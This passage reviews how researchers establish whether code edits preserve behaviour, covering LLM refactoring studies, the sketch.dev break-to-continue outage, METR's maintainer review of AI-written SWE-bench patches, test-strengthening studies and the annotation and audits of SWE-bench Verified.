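| Collection | Refactorings compared | Changed behaviour | Changed behaviour but passed the existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 766 | 194 (25%) | 42 |
| APPS | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 91 |

The share ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, with Olmo-3, Qwen-2.5, CodeLlama and StarChat2 in between. Requests to simplify a program led to changes about as often as requests to speed it up, even though simplifying usually takes less drastic rewriting. Much stronger models are now available, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current models make such changes.

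The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 changes, or 22%. They did no better on APPS, which has about 21 tests per problem, than on MBPP, which has three. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests follow the same paths through the code.

Leaving out the 830 failures probably makes the models look better. Under Gheyi and colleagues' definition for Java, a refactoring that no longer compiles has changed behaviour. If all 830 counted as changes, the overall share would be 40% instead of 26%, although some of the timeouts may have had other causes.

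Nobody has asked people to judge these refactorings, but the mutant studies allow a rough estimate of how often they would be wrong. If 26% of edits change behaviour, raters with the error rates of Acree's programmers would be wrong about 6% of the edits they passed as harmless, and raters with the error rates from the duels would be wrong about 16%. Both figures are far below two thirds because most of the edits are harmless. When breaks are much rarer, false alarms become the larger problem because they can outnumber the real breaks.

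The estimate assumes that people judge refactorings as accurately as mutants. They might do worse, because a refactoring can rewrite a whole function, or better, because many of the changes may be easy to see. The 202 changes that passed the tests would be well suited to testing this assumption, because each comes with an input that proves the right answer.

### Two ways to settle the ground truth

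Two studies of refactoring tools used very different methods to get reliable labels for testing language models. For Java, Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 user-reported bugs in the refactoring features of three programming environments. In 185 cases the refactored program did not compile, and the researchers stored the compiler's error messages as evidence. In the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently, and for each of these they provide a short test that passes on the original program and fails on the refactored one.

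A label backed by such a test depends on judgment only about whether the difference matters. The evidence is also short, as the original programs average 11 lines and the tests for the 41 behaviour changes average 15. Yet people can find such changes hard to follow. In one of the bugs, IntelliJ IDEA moves code into a new method and passes it a missing array element, causing a crash. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced developers of the tool did not understand the change from the initial bug report.

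For Python, Oliveira and colleagues had one developer with ten years of Python experience label 217 refactorings that the tool Rope had made to TextBlob, a library for processing natural language. The developer saw only the diff and the criteria for preserving behaviour, and wrote a brief justification for each label. The developer judged that 64 of the 217 refactorings changed behaviour.

The language model GPT-5.2 Thinking received the same diffs and flagged all 64 that the developer had flagged, plus another 133 that the developer had passed. Its objections mostly concerned code outside the diff, such as callers, subclasses and other projects that use the library. Nobody has checked the 133 against the full codebase. If the developer's 64 are all correct, the true number of behaviour changes could be anywhere from about 64 to 197, or 29% to 91% of the refactorings.

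Outside confirmation covers only a small part of the labels. Oliveira and colleagues grouped the 64 changes into 13 distinct bugs and reported them to Rope's maintainers, who accepted 12 and reclassified the other, a change to a special method that creates objects, as a request for a feature that Rope does not support. This is good evidence that the developer was mostly right to flag these changes. It doesn't cover the 153 refactorings that the developer passed, which are the labels that matter most for finding out whether people miss broken edits.

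### What the diff leaves out

In two of the Python refactorings, whether behaviour changed depended on code outside the diff. Both applied Inline Method, which should replace every call to a method with the method's contents and then delete the method. TextBlob's `WordList` class is a list that converts each piece of text it receives into a `Word` object. In one case, Rope deleted the class's `extend` method, which adds several elements at once. The program still ran without error, because Python's built-in list has a method of the same name. But the built-in method skips the conversion, so the list now contained ordinary text instead of `Word` objects.

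In the other case, Rope deleted the `upper` method of the same class. The diff showed no remaining calls to it, and the developer labelled the edit behaviour-preserving. According to GPT-5.2's response, however, any code elsewhere that calls `upper` on a `WordList` would now fail. This objection is serious because the library's users write their own programs around it. The label followed from what the developer was shown and told to assume, so a more experienced developer under the same rules would probably have chosen the same label.

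A wider view would not settle every such case, because definitions of unchanged behaviour also differ. Gheyi and colleagues compare only the public methods that both versions share, so the loss of `upper` would not by itself count as a change, even if many of the library's users depended on it.

Gheyi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to judge from diffs whether 44 refactorings of large open-source Java projects preserved behaviour. It could answer "unknown", and did so for 18 of them, mainly because the diff did not show all the callers, subclasses or imports that the edit could affect. Two of the researchers then independently checked whether the visible lines supported each answer, and agreed on 42 of the 44. They warn that their decisions do not prove that behaviour was preserved.

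People can spot some behaviour changes when they are plain from the diff. In one refactoring, Rope replaced a fixed value in a class with a call to a new function, but defined the function below the class. Python runs a class definition as soon as it reaches the class, so the program failed when it loaded. The developer saw the problem, but the smaller model that Oliveira and colleagues used for their main evaluation missed it. They think people take in Python's indentation, which marks where a class ends, more easily than the model did.

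### A moved line and an outage

Reviewers can also miss a change that is in plain view. In August 2025 the security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to an outage at sketch.dev, whose developers had used a language model for refactoring. As Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, summarises the case, the model moved a block of code from one file to another and changed one word on the way:

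```
- break
+ continue
```

Inside a loop, `break` ends the loop and `continue` starts its next round. A simplified loop of this kind shows the effect:

```
while True:
    result, error = fetch_next()
    if error:
        log(error)
        break        # became: continue
```

With `break`, the program records the error and stops trying. With `continue`, it records the error and immediately tries again, looping forever if the error persists, which crashed the system.

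A person had reviewed the edit. *Let AI Dangle*, by flyingpenguin, quotes the company's account, in which the developers say of the changed word that "we didn't notice it during code review". They explain that a diff shows moved code as a block of deleted lines and a block of added lines. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can recognise a file that someone has moved and altered, but not a block within a file. The reviewer therefore has to compare a large red block with an almost identical green one and find the one difference by eye.

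The company adds that moved code used to deserve more trust. A person who moves code cuts and pastes it, so any later change is intentional. A coding model writes the block out again and can make copying errors. To avoid this, the developers gave their tool a clipboard so that it can move text without rewriting it.

Commentators disagree about the right lesson. The commentary in flyingpenguin objects to the clipboard and argues that the company should have improved its reviewing and made a named person answerable for every change an AI makes. A reader commenting on Schneier's post wondered why the team relied on manual review at all, and proposed running automated tests on both versions and reading only the changed lines that the tests miss. Schneier thinks that patches can prevent this particular failure but that the larger problem is much harder.

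The case suggests that asking reviewers to be more careful would help little, because their attention is least reliable when the old and new code are nearly identical. Comparing the deleted block directly with the added one would have left the reviewer a single differing word to check. Ordinary tests might have missed the change, since `break` and `continue` behave differently here only when an error occurs.

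Moving code can change what it does, even if the text is copied exactly. In one of the Java bugs, the Eclipse development environment moved a method from a class to its subclass. The method contained the call `super.k()`, which runs the parent class's version of `k`. The subclass had a different parent, so the same call now ran different code, and the program printed 20 instead of 10. Comparing the two blocks would have shown no difference in that call. To notice the change, a reader has to work out what each name refers to in its new location, which takes knowledge of both classes.

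### Inputs that nobody imagines

To find a behaviour change, reviewers usually have to think of an input that reveals it, and people tend to think of ordinary inputs. So they can easily miss the `None` case in the `items` example, or a double hyphen in the middle of a word.

Specialists overlook such cases too. One mutant in the Code Defenders data returns an ordinary `ArrayList` where the original returns a one-element list made by Java's `Collections.singletonList`. It is not unusual for a caller to add elements to a list it receives. Java does not allow changes to a singleton list, so the original would then raise an exception and the mutant would not. Yet Straubinger and colleagues write that a test can distinguish them only by inspecting the type of the list.

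Generated inputs compensate for some of this, because a fuzzer has no sense of what is ordinary. They have limits of their own, however. If a share *p* of inputs reveals a difference, then *n* inputs drawn independently all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 2,000 inputs, the chance of missing a difference is about 5% when *p* is 0.15%. Finding no difference on 2,000 inputs is therefore good evidence that the edit changes behaviour for fewer than about one input in 700. But a difference that appears for only one input in a million would go undetected 99.8% of the time. These figures are only a guide, because fuzzers do not draw inputs fully independently. The 2,605 refactorings in which Dristi and Dwyer found no difference probably include some that do change behaviour.

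Human readers and fuzzers are likely to miss different cases. A reader who sees `contains("--")` can work out which text would cause trouble, however rare that text is. A fuzzer may generate a combination of values that no reader would consider. Differential testing is therefore a useful check on human labels, though neither method is complete.

### One failing input against any amount of reading

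A single input that produces different outputs before and after an edit proves that the edit changed behaviour, but a label of "unchanged" usually means only that the rater looked for a difference and found none. Labels would be more informative if "changed" came with the input and both outputs, and if "unchanged" were replaced by "no difference found" with a note of what the rater checked, such as whether they searched for callers and which unusual inputs they tried. Users of the labels could then tell a five-minute look at the diff from a thorough search.

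A failing input is conclusive only if the input and the difference it reveals both count, and people can also wrongly reject a correct edit. Besides their 226 faulty refactorings, Gheyi and colleagues assembled 50 correct ones, for which a test generator had found no difference between the two versions. GPT-5.4 judged 48 of the 50 correctly. It rejected one that renamed a field and another that moved a field to a subclass, and supplied a test for each. The tests revealed a difference, but only by accessing a field through reflection. The researchers exclude such access, so they counted both rejections as false alarms.

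These errors came from a model, but a careful human rater could make them just as easily, and in some projects they would not be errors. Many Java programs use libraries that convert objects to text by reading their field names through reflection, so renaming a field can change the output that users receive. Raters therefore need to know before they start whether differences that arise through reflection count as changes in behaviour. Without such a rule, more thorough raters will report more differences, and they will look less accurate if a study scores them against reference labels that ignore those differences.

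### What a proof can settle

Formal equivalence checking tries to prove that no input makes the original and edited code behave differently, instead of searching for such an input. No method works for all programs, but several work for particular kinds.

If a function accepts few enough inputs, a computer can try them all. It can try the 65,536 possible inputs to a function of two bytes in a moment, but a function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is too many.

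Testing a few inputs is sometimes enough to show that an edit leaves behaviour unchanged, because of what the reader already knows about the program. Acree's example is programs that calculate polynomials of degree less than five. If two such programs agree on five different values, they agree on every value. The difference between the two polynomials also has a degree below five, so it can be zero at no more than four points unless it is zero everywhere. This works only if the edited program still calculates such a polynomial, which someone has to establish from the code.

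Comparing compiled code, as in the Code Defenders study, can also prove that an edit leaves behaviour unchanged, and it takes little computation. It succeeds when an edit changes only how the code is written. For instance, it detected a mutant that split a variable's declaration and first assignment over two lines. It detected an estimated 41.5% of the equivalent mutants with the extra optimisation step and 16.7% without it.

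A person can quickly see that some of the mutants it missed leave behaviour unchanged. One adds 0.0 to the absolute value of a complex number. An optimiser cannot delete every addition of 0.0, because computer arithmetic distinguishes 0.0 from −0.0, and adding 0.0 turns −0.0 into 0.0. A reader who knows that this absolute value is never −0.0 can see that the addition has no effect here. Another mutant takes the absolute value of an item's position in a list just after the program has confirmed that the item is there, so the position cannot be negative and nothing changes. Both proofs need a fact from elsewhere in the program, and people are good at supplying such facts.

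More powerful tools accept a wider range of edits, but they have limits. The Rust toolchain handles only refactorings that move code into helper functions, and its proofs are only as reliable as its translation of the program for Coq. Kappé's method would not show that the `>` and `>=` versions above are equivalent, since that depends on what the comparisons mean. Two functions proved to return the same values can still differ in speed or in what they write to a log.

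The Code Defenders study used human judgement last, which is a good model for researchers who need reliable labels. Tests refuted equivalence for 91% of the mutants, and compiled code proved it for another 2%. Human readers had to judge only the remaining 7%, where their opinion was the best evidence available. But the researchers had more than 1,100 tests per class, written by students over five years.

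## What happens when reviewers and tests disagree?

Tests and human reviewers often give opposite verdicts on the same patch. Either may be wrong, or the reviewer may object to something the tests don't measure. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers rejected most of the AI-written patches they reviewed, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged, so a rejection alone is weak evidence that a patch is bad.

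### Four maintainers and 343 patches

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing framework. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 47 randomly drawn human-written patches and 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the model patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and were included only as a side check.

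Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood before each fix. For each patch, the maintainer decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far it had come towards being mergeable. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

The review differed from ordinary reviewing in two ways. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the service that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on proposed changes. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the models to write proper ones.

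The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR counted every AI patch that failed the tests as rejected, and found that the models' acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below their test scores. It then divided the acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

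The mix of rejection reasons (an unresolved issue, damage to other code or poor code quality) varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches because many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

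The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the large gap there may partly reflect that maintainer's strictness. No patch had two reviewers, so nobody can calculate how far the maintainers agreed. The maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

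Each model had one attempt at each task and no chance to respond to feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this evidence weak. Among models that were state of the art at their release, the difference is 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

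### What dividing by 68% assumes

The adjustment treats the rejected human patches as a measure of the reviewers' noise. To see when this works, let *T* be the share of a model's patches that pass the tests and *G* the share that pass and also deserve to be merged. If maintainers accept a good patch with probability *s* and a bad one with probability *f*, the share they accept is

*M* = *sG* + *f*(*T* − *G*).

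Dividing *M* by 0.68 gives *G* if *s* = 0.68 and *f* = 0. In other words, maintainers must wrongly reject good AI patches exactly as often as good human ones, and must never accept a bad patch. (This is the correction formula for label errors with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1.) For other values, the true share is

*G* = (*M* − *fT*) / (*s* − *f*).

With *T* = 58% and *M* = 23%, the result changes considerably:

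| Good AI patches accepted | Bad AI patches accepted | True share of mergeable patches | Gap to the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0% | 34% | 24 points |
| 50% | 0% | 46% | 12 points |
| 80% | 0% | 29% | 29 points |
| 68% | 10% | 30% | 28 points |
| 68% | 20% | 24% | 34 points |
| 50% | 10% | 43% | 15 points |

The adjusted gap could be too large or too small. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised human patches from their projects' history and AI patches by their style. If either made them kinder to the human patches, the adjusted gap is too large. But the human patches came from a random half of the tasks, while the AI patches came only from tasks that a model had passed. Those tasks were probably easier, and reviewers find less to object to in a simple patch. Maintainers may therefore have accepted good AI patches more than 68% of the time, which would make the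 adjusted gap too small.

The adjusted gap is also too small if maintainers accept bad patches. If they accept a fifth of them, the true gap is 34 points, almost the same as with no adjustment. In the side check, the 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 issues, and maintainers approved a patch for only one of those issues. If the tests were right about all 27, maintainers accepted a bad patch in about 4% of cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR did not choose these patches at random, and faults that tests catch may be easier to see than faults that tests miss.

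The calculation also assumes that all 47 human patches deserved to be merged. If one in ten did not, and maintainers rejected those correctly, they accepted about 76% of the good ones and the gap grows to 28 points. METR's progress estimates suggest that many of the rejections were close calls. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so roughly half of the rejected ones must have reached that level. When METR counted every test-passing patch at that level as a success, the unadjusted gap was 23.8 points. Dividing the success rate by the human patches' 85% would reduce the gap to about 18 points.

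With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That uncertainty alone could put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 15 to 29 points, and METR's confidence intervals don't include it.

A gap very probably exists, but the figure of 24 points is much less certain. If there were no gap, every test-passing AI patch would have to deserve merging, and the maintainers would have rejected 60% of good AI patches but only 32% of good human ones. Such a large difference is hard to explain by recognition or style alone.

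### An earlier study with a longer checklist

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reported a starker result from a much smaller sample. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and from Hypothesis, a Python tool that generates test inputs. It passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR researchers, who did not maintain either project, then reviewed 15 of its patches. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of those four.

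A patch failed this review if it had any of five kinds of fault. Of the four test-passing patches, one had incorrect core functionality, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which was enough to fail them, but METR told the maintainers in the later study to overlook that fault. The tasks were also much larger, with human patches averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

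The two results are compatible even without these differences. If reviewers would accept 40% of test-passing patches, they would reject every patch in a sample of four about 13% of the time.

One of the four shows how a patch can work and still fail the review. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji or accented letters. METR's reviewer called the agent's function and the human's "functionally identical", but marked the agent's patch down for its tests, documentation, formatting and verbosity. The two functions are identical only if callers must pass whole numbers, because for a start position of 0.5 the agent's code raises an error and the human's returns text.

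### Adding tests until wrong patches fail

Several researchers have looked for wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified by running more tests, because anyone can rerun a failing test, whereas a maintainer's rejection is a judgment.

The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developer changed when fixing the issue. Wang and colleagues also ran all the other tests in each project on 877 passing patches from three tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference patch passed. One patch changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, and an existing test of the matching decoder failed. This step needed little human judgment, because the researchers only had to discard tests of coding conventions and tests whose results varied from run to run.

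The researchers then had a language model write tests that pass on the AI's patch and fail on the reference patch, or the reverse. These tests revealed differences in 29.6% of the patches. A difference from the reference is not always an error, so this time one author judged a sample of 77 patches by hand and consulted a second author about unclear cases. They found 22 patches wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the 51 discussed earlier. Half of the 22 wrong patches had already failed the project's own tests.

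From their sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about six points. The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. Their method has two stages:

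1. A language model writes tests for code that the reference patch affects, including lines that the tests so far have not run.
2. A language model makes subtly faulty versions of the reference patch, much like the mutants in mutation testing. For each faulty version that still passes, it writes a test to catch it.

Three language models vote on whether each altered version behaves differently from the reference. An earlier tool, UTBoost, also uses a language model to write extra tests, but Yu and colleagues report that its tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches.

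People mainly read the new tests, not the rejected patches. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 whose new tests required details specific to the reference patch, and corrected those tests. Excluding these 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, so nearly a quarter of the reported rejections depend on the corrections being right. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks whose tests were too strict before correction. It doesn't measure how many correct patches the final tests still reject.

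Two of the researchers also read 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for correct patches, so their counts could not measure how often the tests had rejected one.

In the paper's main example, the patches had to resolve a Django issue by passing a database password through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI-written patches did not, and they failed a new test that used a password of another type, such as a whole number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. The patches are wrong if Django should accept such passwords, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention them. Wang and colleagues might have left a case like this undecided.

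The studies therefore mean different things by a "wrong" patch:

| Study | A patch counts as wrong if | What people read | Share of test-passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, existing tests | It fails a project test that the reference passes | Which tests concern only conventions | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, generated tests | A reader finds that it violates the issue or breaks something | 77 patches | About 11% |
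| Yu and colleagues | It fails a strengthened test | The new tests, and 100 rejected patches | 19.8% |
| METR, March 2026 | A maintainer would request changes | Every patch | About 60%, or 42% after adjustment |

The errors affected some agents more than others, so the stronger tests also changed their ranking. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

### Which side is wrong?

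A disagreement between a test and a reviewer can have four causes, and each needs different evidence to settle it:

| Cause | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are too weak | The SymPy patch that let imaginary coordinates through | A legitimate input on which the patch fails |
| The tests are too strict | A test that demands a detail peculiar to the reference patch | A valid alternative fix that fails the test |
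| The reviewer errs | Tool authors accepted a patch that a generated test later exposed | Running the code on the disputed input |
| They answer different questions | The text-cutting function that worked but lacked documentation | Separate labels for behaviour and quality |

Weak tests are common outside SWE-bench too. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined 39 problems in EDIT-Bench whose tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines. In 59% of them, the tests would not have detected a change elsewhere in the file. A reviewer who rejects an edit for such a change can easily be right even when every test passes.

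The same benchmark also contains tests that no correct edit could pass. Its problems include 15 that none of 40 models solved, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur traced 11 of those failures to faults in the benchmark, including impossible test conditions and requirements that the task did not state. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to screen out tests that reject valid fixes. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, which assumes that no such tests remained. Its side check found one exception, and correcting for it barely changed the results.

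It can be hard to tell an overly strict test from a reasonable one. In the August 2025 study, one task was to add support for type aliases (alternative names for data types) to Hypothesis. The agent's patch handled the example in the issue but failed two tests because it ignored any custom generator that a user had registered for an alias. The issue does not explicitly include this requirement, but a comment below it suggests treating aliases much like an existing feature, which a contributor could take as a hint that custom generators should work too. METR's reviewer agreed with the test result and marked the core functionality as incorrect. A reviewer who treated the issue text alone as the specification could just as reasonably conclude that the tests were too strict.

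Reviewer errors are the least well measured of the four. Maintainers rejected 32% of human patches, but nobody has separated the mistaken rejections from those due to changed standards or legitimate objections. Wrong acceptances would be easier to find. Running strengthened tests, such as those from SWE-ABS, on the roughly 105 AI patches that the maintainers accepted would show how many are faulty, though a person would still have to check that each failing test uses a legitimate input.

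Many disagreements disappear once the two questions have separate labels. METR's rejection reasons partly separate them. If a patch passes the tests but a reviewer rejects it because it doesn't fix the issue or because it breaks other code, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A rejection based only on style doesn't conflict with the tests. Researchers who need ground truth for behaviour should therefore count only the first kind of rejection. Otherwise, a checker that correctly accepts a working patch with poor style will appear to be wrong.

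### Benchmarks that ask whether a maintainer would merge

Some newer benchmarks assess whether a maintainer would merge a change. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, maintainers write criteria, some of which are blockers, requirements without which they would not merge a change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the others receive a weighted total of the criteria they meet.

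Maintainers do not read each model's patch. They set the criteria in advance, and programs apply them. As Cognition explains in its account of the first version, whose method the new one largely keeps, the grading includes:

- tests of behaviour, which a language model may adapt to the names and error messages in the patch;
- the patch's own tests, which must fail on the original code;
- limits on which files a patch may change and how large it may be;
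- a language model's assessment of code quality against written instructions.

This avoids the problem of a maintainer judging the same patch differently on different days, but any mistake in a criterion affects every model. Cognition therefore has each task's author write a deliberately wrong solution meant to pass, to find tests that are too weak, and a valid but unusual one, to find tests that are too strict.

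The new version has 43% more blockers and emphasises what Cognition calls thoroughness. The thoroughness criteria cover requirements that a model should infer from the instructions and the existing code, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt does not mention. Gaps of this kind in the instructions left Wang and colleagues undecided about 51 patches. In the new version, the maintainer decides in advance what the task implies, so the labels are clear, but they depend on that maintainer's view of what a contributor should have inferred.

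At the launch of version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. A patch that passes every blocker can still lose points on other criteria, so these scores are not merge rates. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have passed all the blockers, and the true share may be much higher.

Code that behaves correctly can also fail because of a blocker. In one task from the first version, a model had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, but the patch failed because a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere other than the rest. That is a sensible reason not to merge the patch, but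 a study of behaviour-preserving edits that used the verdict as ground truth would wrongly record a change in behaviour.

Cognition reports that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer classification errors than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same post it gives 81% as the reduction in false positives alone, compared with SWE-Bench Pro. The figure is hard to interpret because Cognition doesn't explain how it established the correct verdicts. Cognition also doesn't describe a trial in which maintainers judged finished patches without seeing the grader's result, which would be the most direct test of whether the criteria predict which patches maintainers would merge.

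Grading the projects' original merged changes by FrontierCode's criteria would be another useful test, because it would provide a human baseline for its scores, comparable to METR's 68%. Merged human code is an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the project's own change, and the audits behind these revisions often found subtle faults in the original code, including a security vulnerability that Cognition reported to the maintainers. METR's maintainers also rejected a third of the merged human code they reviewed.

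## Did hand-checking make SWE-bench a reliable measure?

Hand-checking made SWE-bench fairer but left in many faulty tasks, which distort the scores more as models improve. Reviewers labelled the tasks and the tests used to grade edits, not the edits themselves. A faulty test can misgrade every model's patch for a task, so one wrong label can affect every score on the benchmark.

### Three developers for every task

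Some of SWE-bench's tests check for behavior that the issue never mentions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a case from scikit-learn. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they had missed something. The project's developers decided to retire the setting, so the test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording they had agreed on in a discussion that the model cannot see.

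To remove such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, and each candidate had to pass an onboarding test built from those tasks. The developers then labelled 1,699 randomly drawn tasks, and three people worked separately on each.

The rubric, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, told raters to read the issue, the reference patch and the tests, but not the discussion below the issue. They had to imagine an engineer who knew only the issue text and the codebase, and answer two main questions:

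| Score | Is the issue clear enough? | Would the tests accept all reasonable solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, the requirements are clear | Yes |
| 1 | It has gaps, but there is a sensible reading | They accept most, but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague and leaves room for ambiguity | They may reject perfectly reasonable ones |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand | They are too narrow or too broad, or test something else |

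Raters justified each score in at least 100 characters. Their instructions included a warning about tests that rely on a new function name or error message missing from the issue. Raters had no separate question about tests so weak that wrong patches pass, and could report them only under "other issues". The campaign therefore did little to screen out the weak tests that Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues later found.

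OpenAI removed a task if any of its three raters gave a score of 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem. Raters objected to the issue text in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of tasks, which left about 540. From these, it kept as many of the harder tasks as possible and drew the rest at random to reach the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

This rule catches more faults than a majority vote would, but it also discards more good tasks. If each rater independently objected to 15% of the good tasks, the rule would remove 1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39% of them. OpenAI accepted that the filter was probably too strict because it wanted more confidence in the remaining tasks.

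The screening raised GPT-4o's score with the best available agent software from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

### How far the raters agreed

OpenAI's announcement reports no agreement score, but OpenAI released all the labels. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper on automatic labelling, reuses them and gives enough counts to reconstruct how often the three raters agreed:

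| | Objections to the issue text | Objections to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters objected | 61 tasks | 321 tasks |
| One or two objected | 589 | 718 |
| Nobody objected | 1,049 | 660 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.10 to 0.41 | 0.36 to 0.43 |

The kappas are given as ranges because the counts combine tasks where one rater objected with tasks where two did. Even the upper ends are far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions. Of the 1,039 tasks whose tests drew an objection, 69% had at least one rater who saw no serious problem.

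Unanimous approval did not guarantee a fair test either. Two researchers reread the tasks on which all three raters had agreed, looking for tests that require an exact error message the task never states. They removed 148 (22%) of the 660 tasks whose tests no rater had objected to. One of these tests requires a Django command to print an exact error message about the value "twelve". The two researchers' kappa on these decisions was 0.928, but they were applying a narrow rule, which makes agreement easier.

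The same fault was about as common in a benchmark that other people had checked. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers other programming languages, 68 annotators followed OpenAI's guidelines, and a pair of annotators labelled each task. The same two researchers reread those labels and removed 384 (23%) of the roughly 1,665 tasks whose tests both annotators had approved. Carelessness would probably have varied more between two separate groups, so the similar rates suggest that people who follow these instructions tend to accept tests that require an exact message, despite the warning.

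### The February 2026 audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault that any of them reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had material faults in their tests or descriptions.

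That is about 82 tasks. In 49 of them, the tests enforce implementation details (OpenAI calls these "narrow" tests). In 26, the tests check functions that the task description leaves out ("wide" tests). The other seven have miscellaneous faults.

One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a narrow test. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in Python code that state a value's expected type. The human developer's patch happened to put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the test file imports it. If a patch solves the problem with a function of any other name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. The 2024 instructions included a warning about tests that depend on a new name in this way, yet the task could only have entered the benchmark if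 all three raters had let it through.

The wide tests often come from changes that did several things at once. In one SymPy task, the original change fixed three issues with the same function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

If the audit is right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. The true number could be higher because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. It was also unlikely to find many weak tests, since it looked only at tasks that a model often failed.

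Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated a lower error rate for the benchmark, between 5% and 10%, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of 6% for the whole benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%.

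Brand and Denain chose a strict criterion, intending their estimate to be an upper bound. They counted one task as faulty because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes, which many engineers would consider a fair extension. OpenAI's minimum estimate is still well above that bound. Among the tasks each team read, Brand and Denain found faults in 35% (95% confidence interval 22% to 50%) and OpenAI in 59% (51% to 67%), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the two samples were different, and OpenAI had many more people looking for faults in each task.

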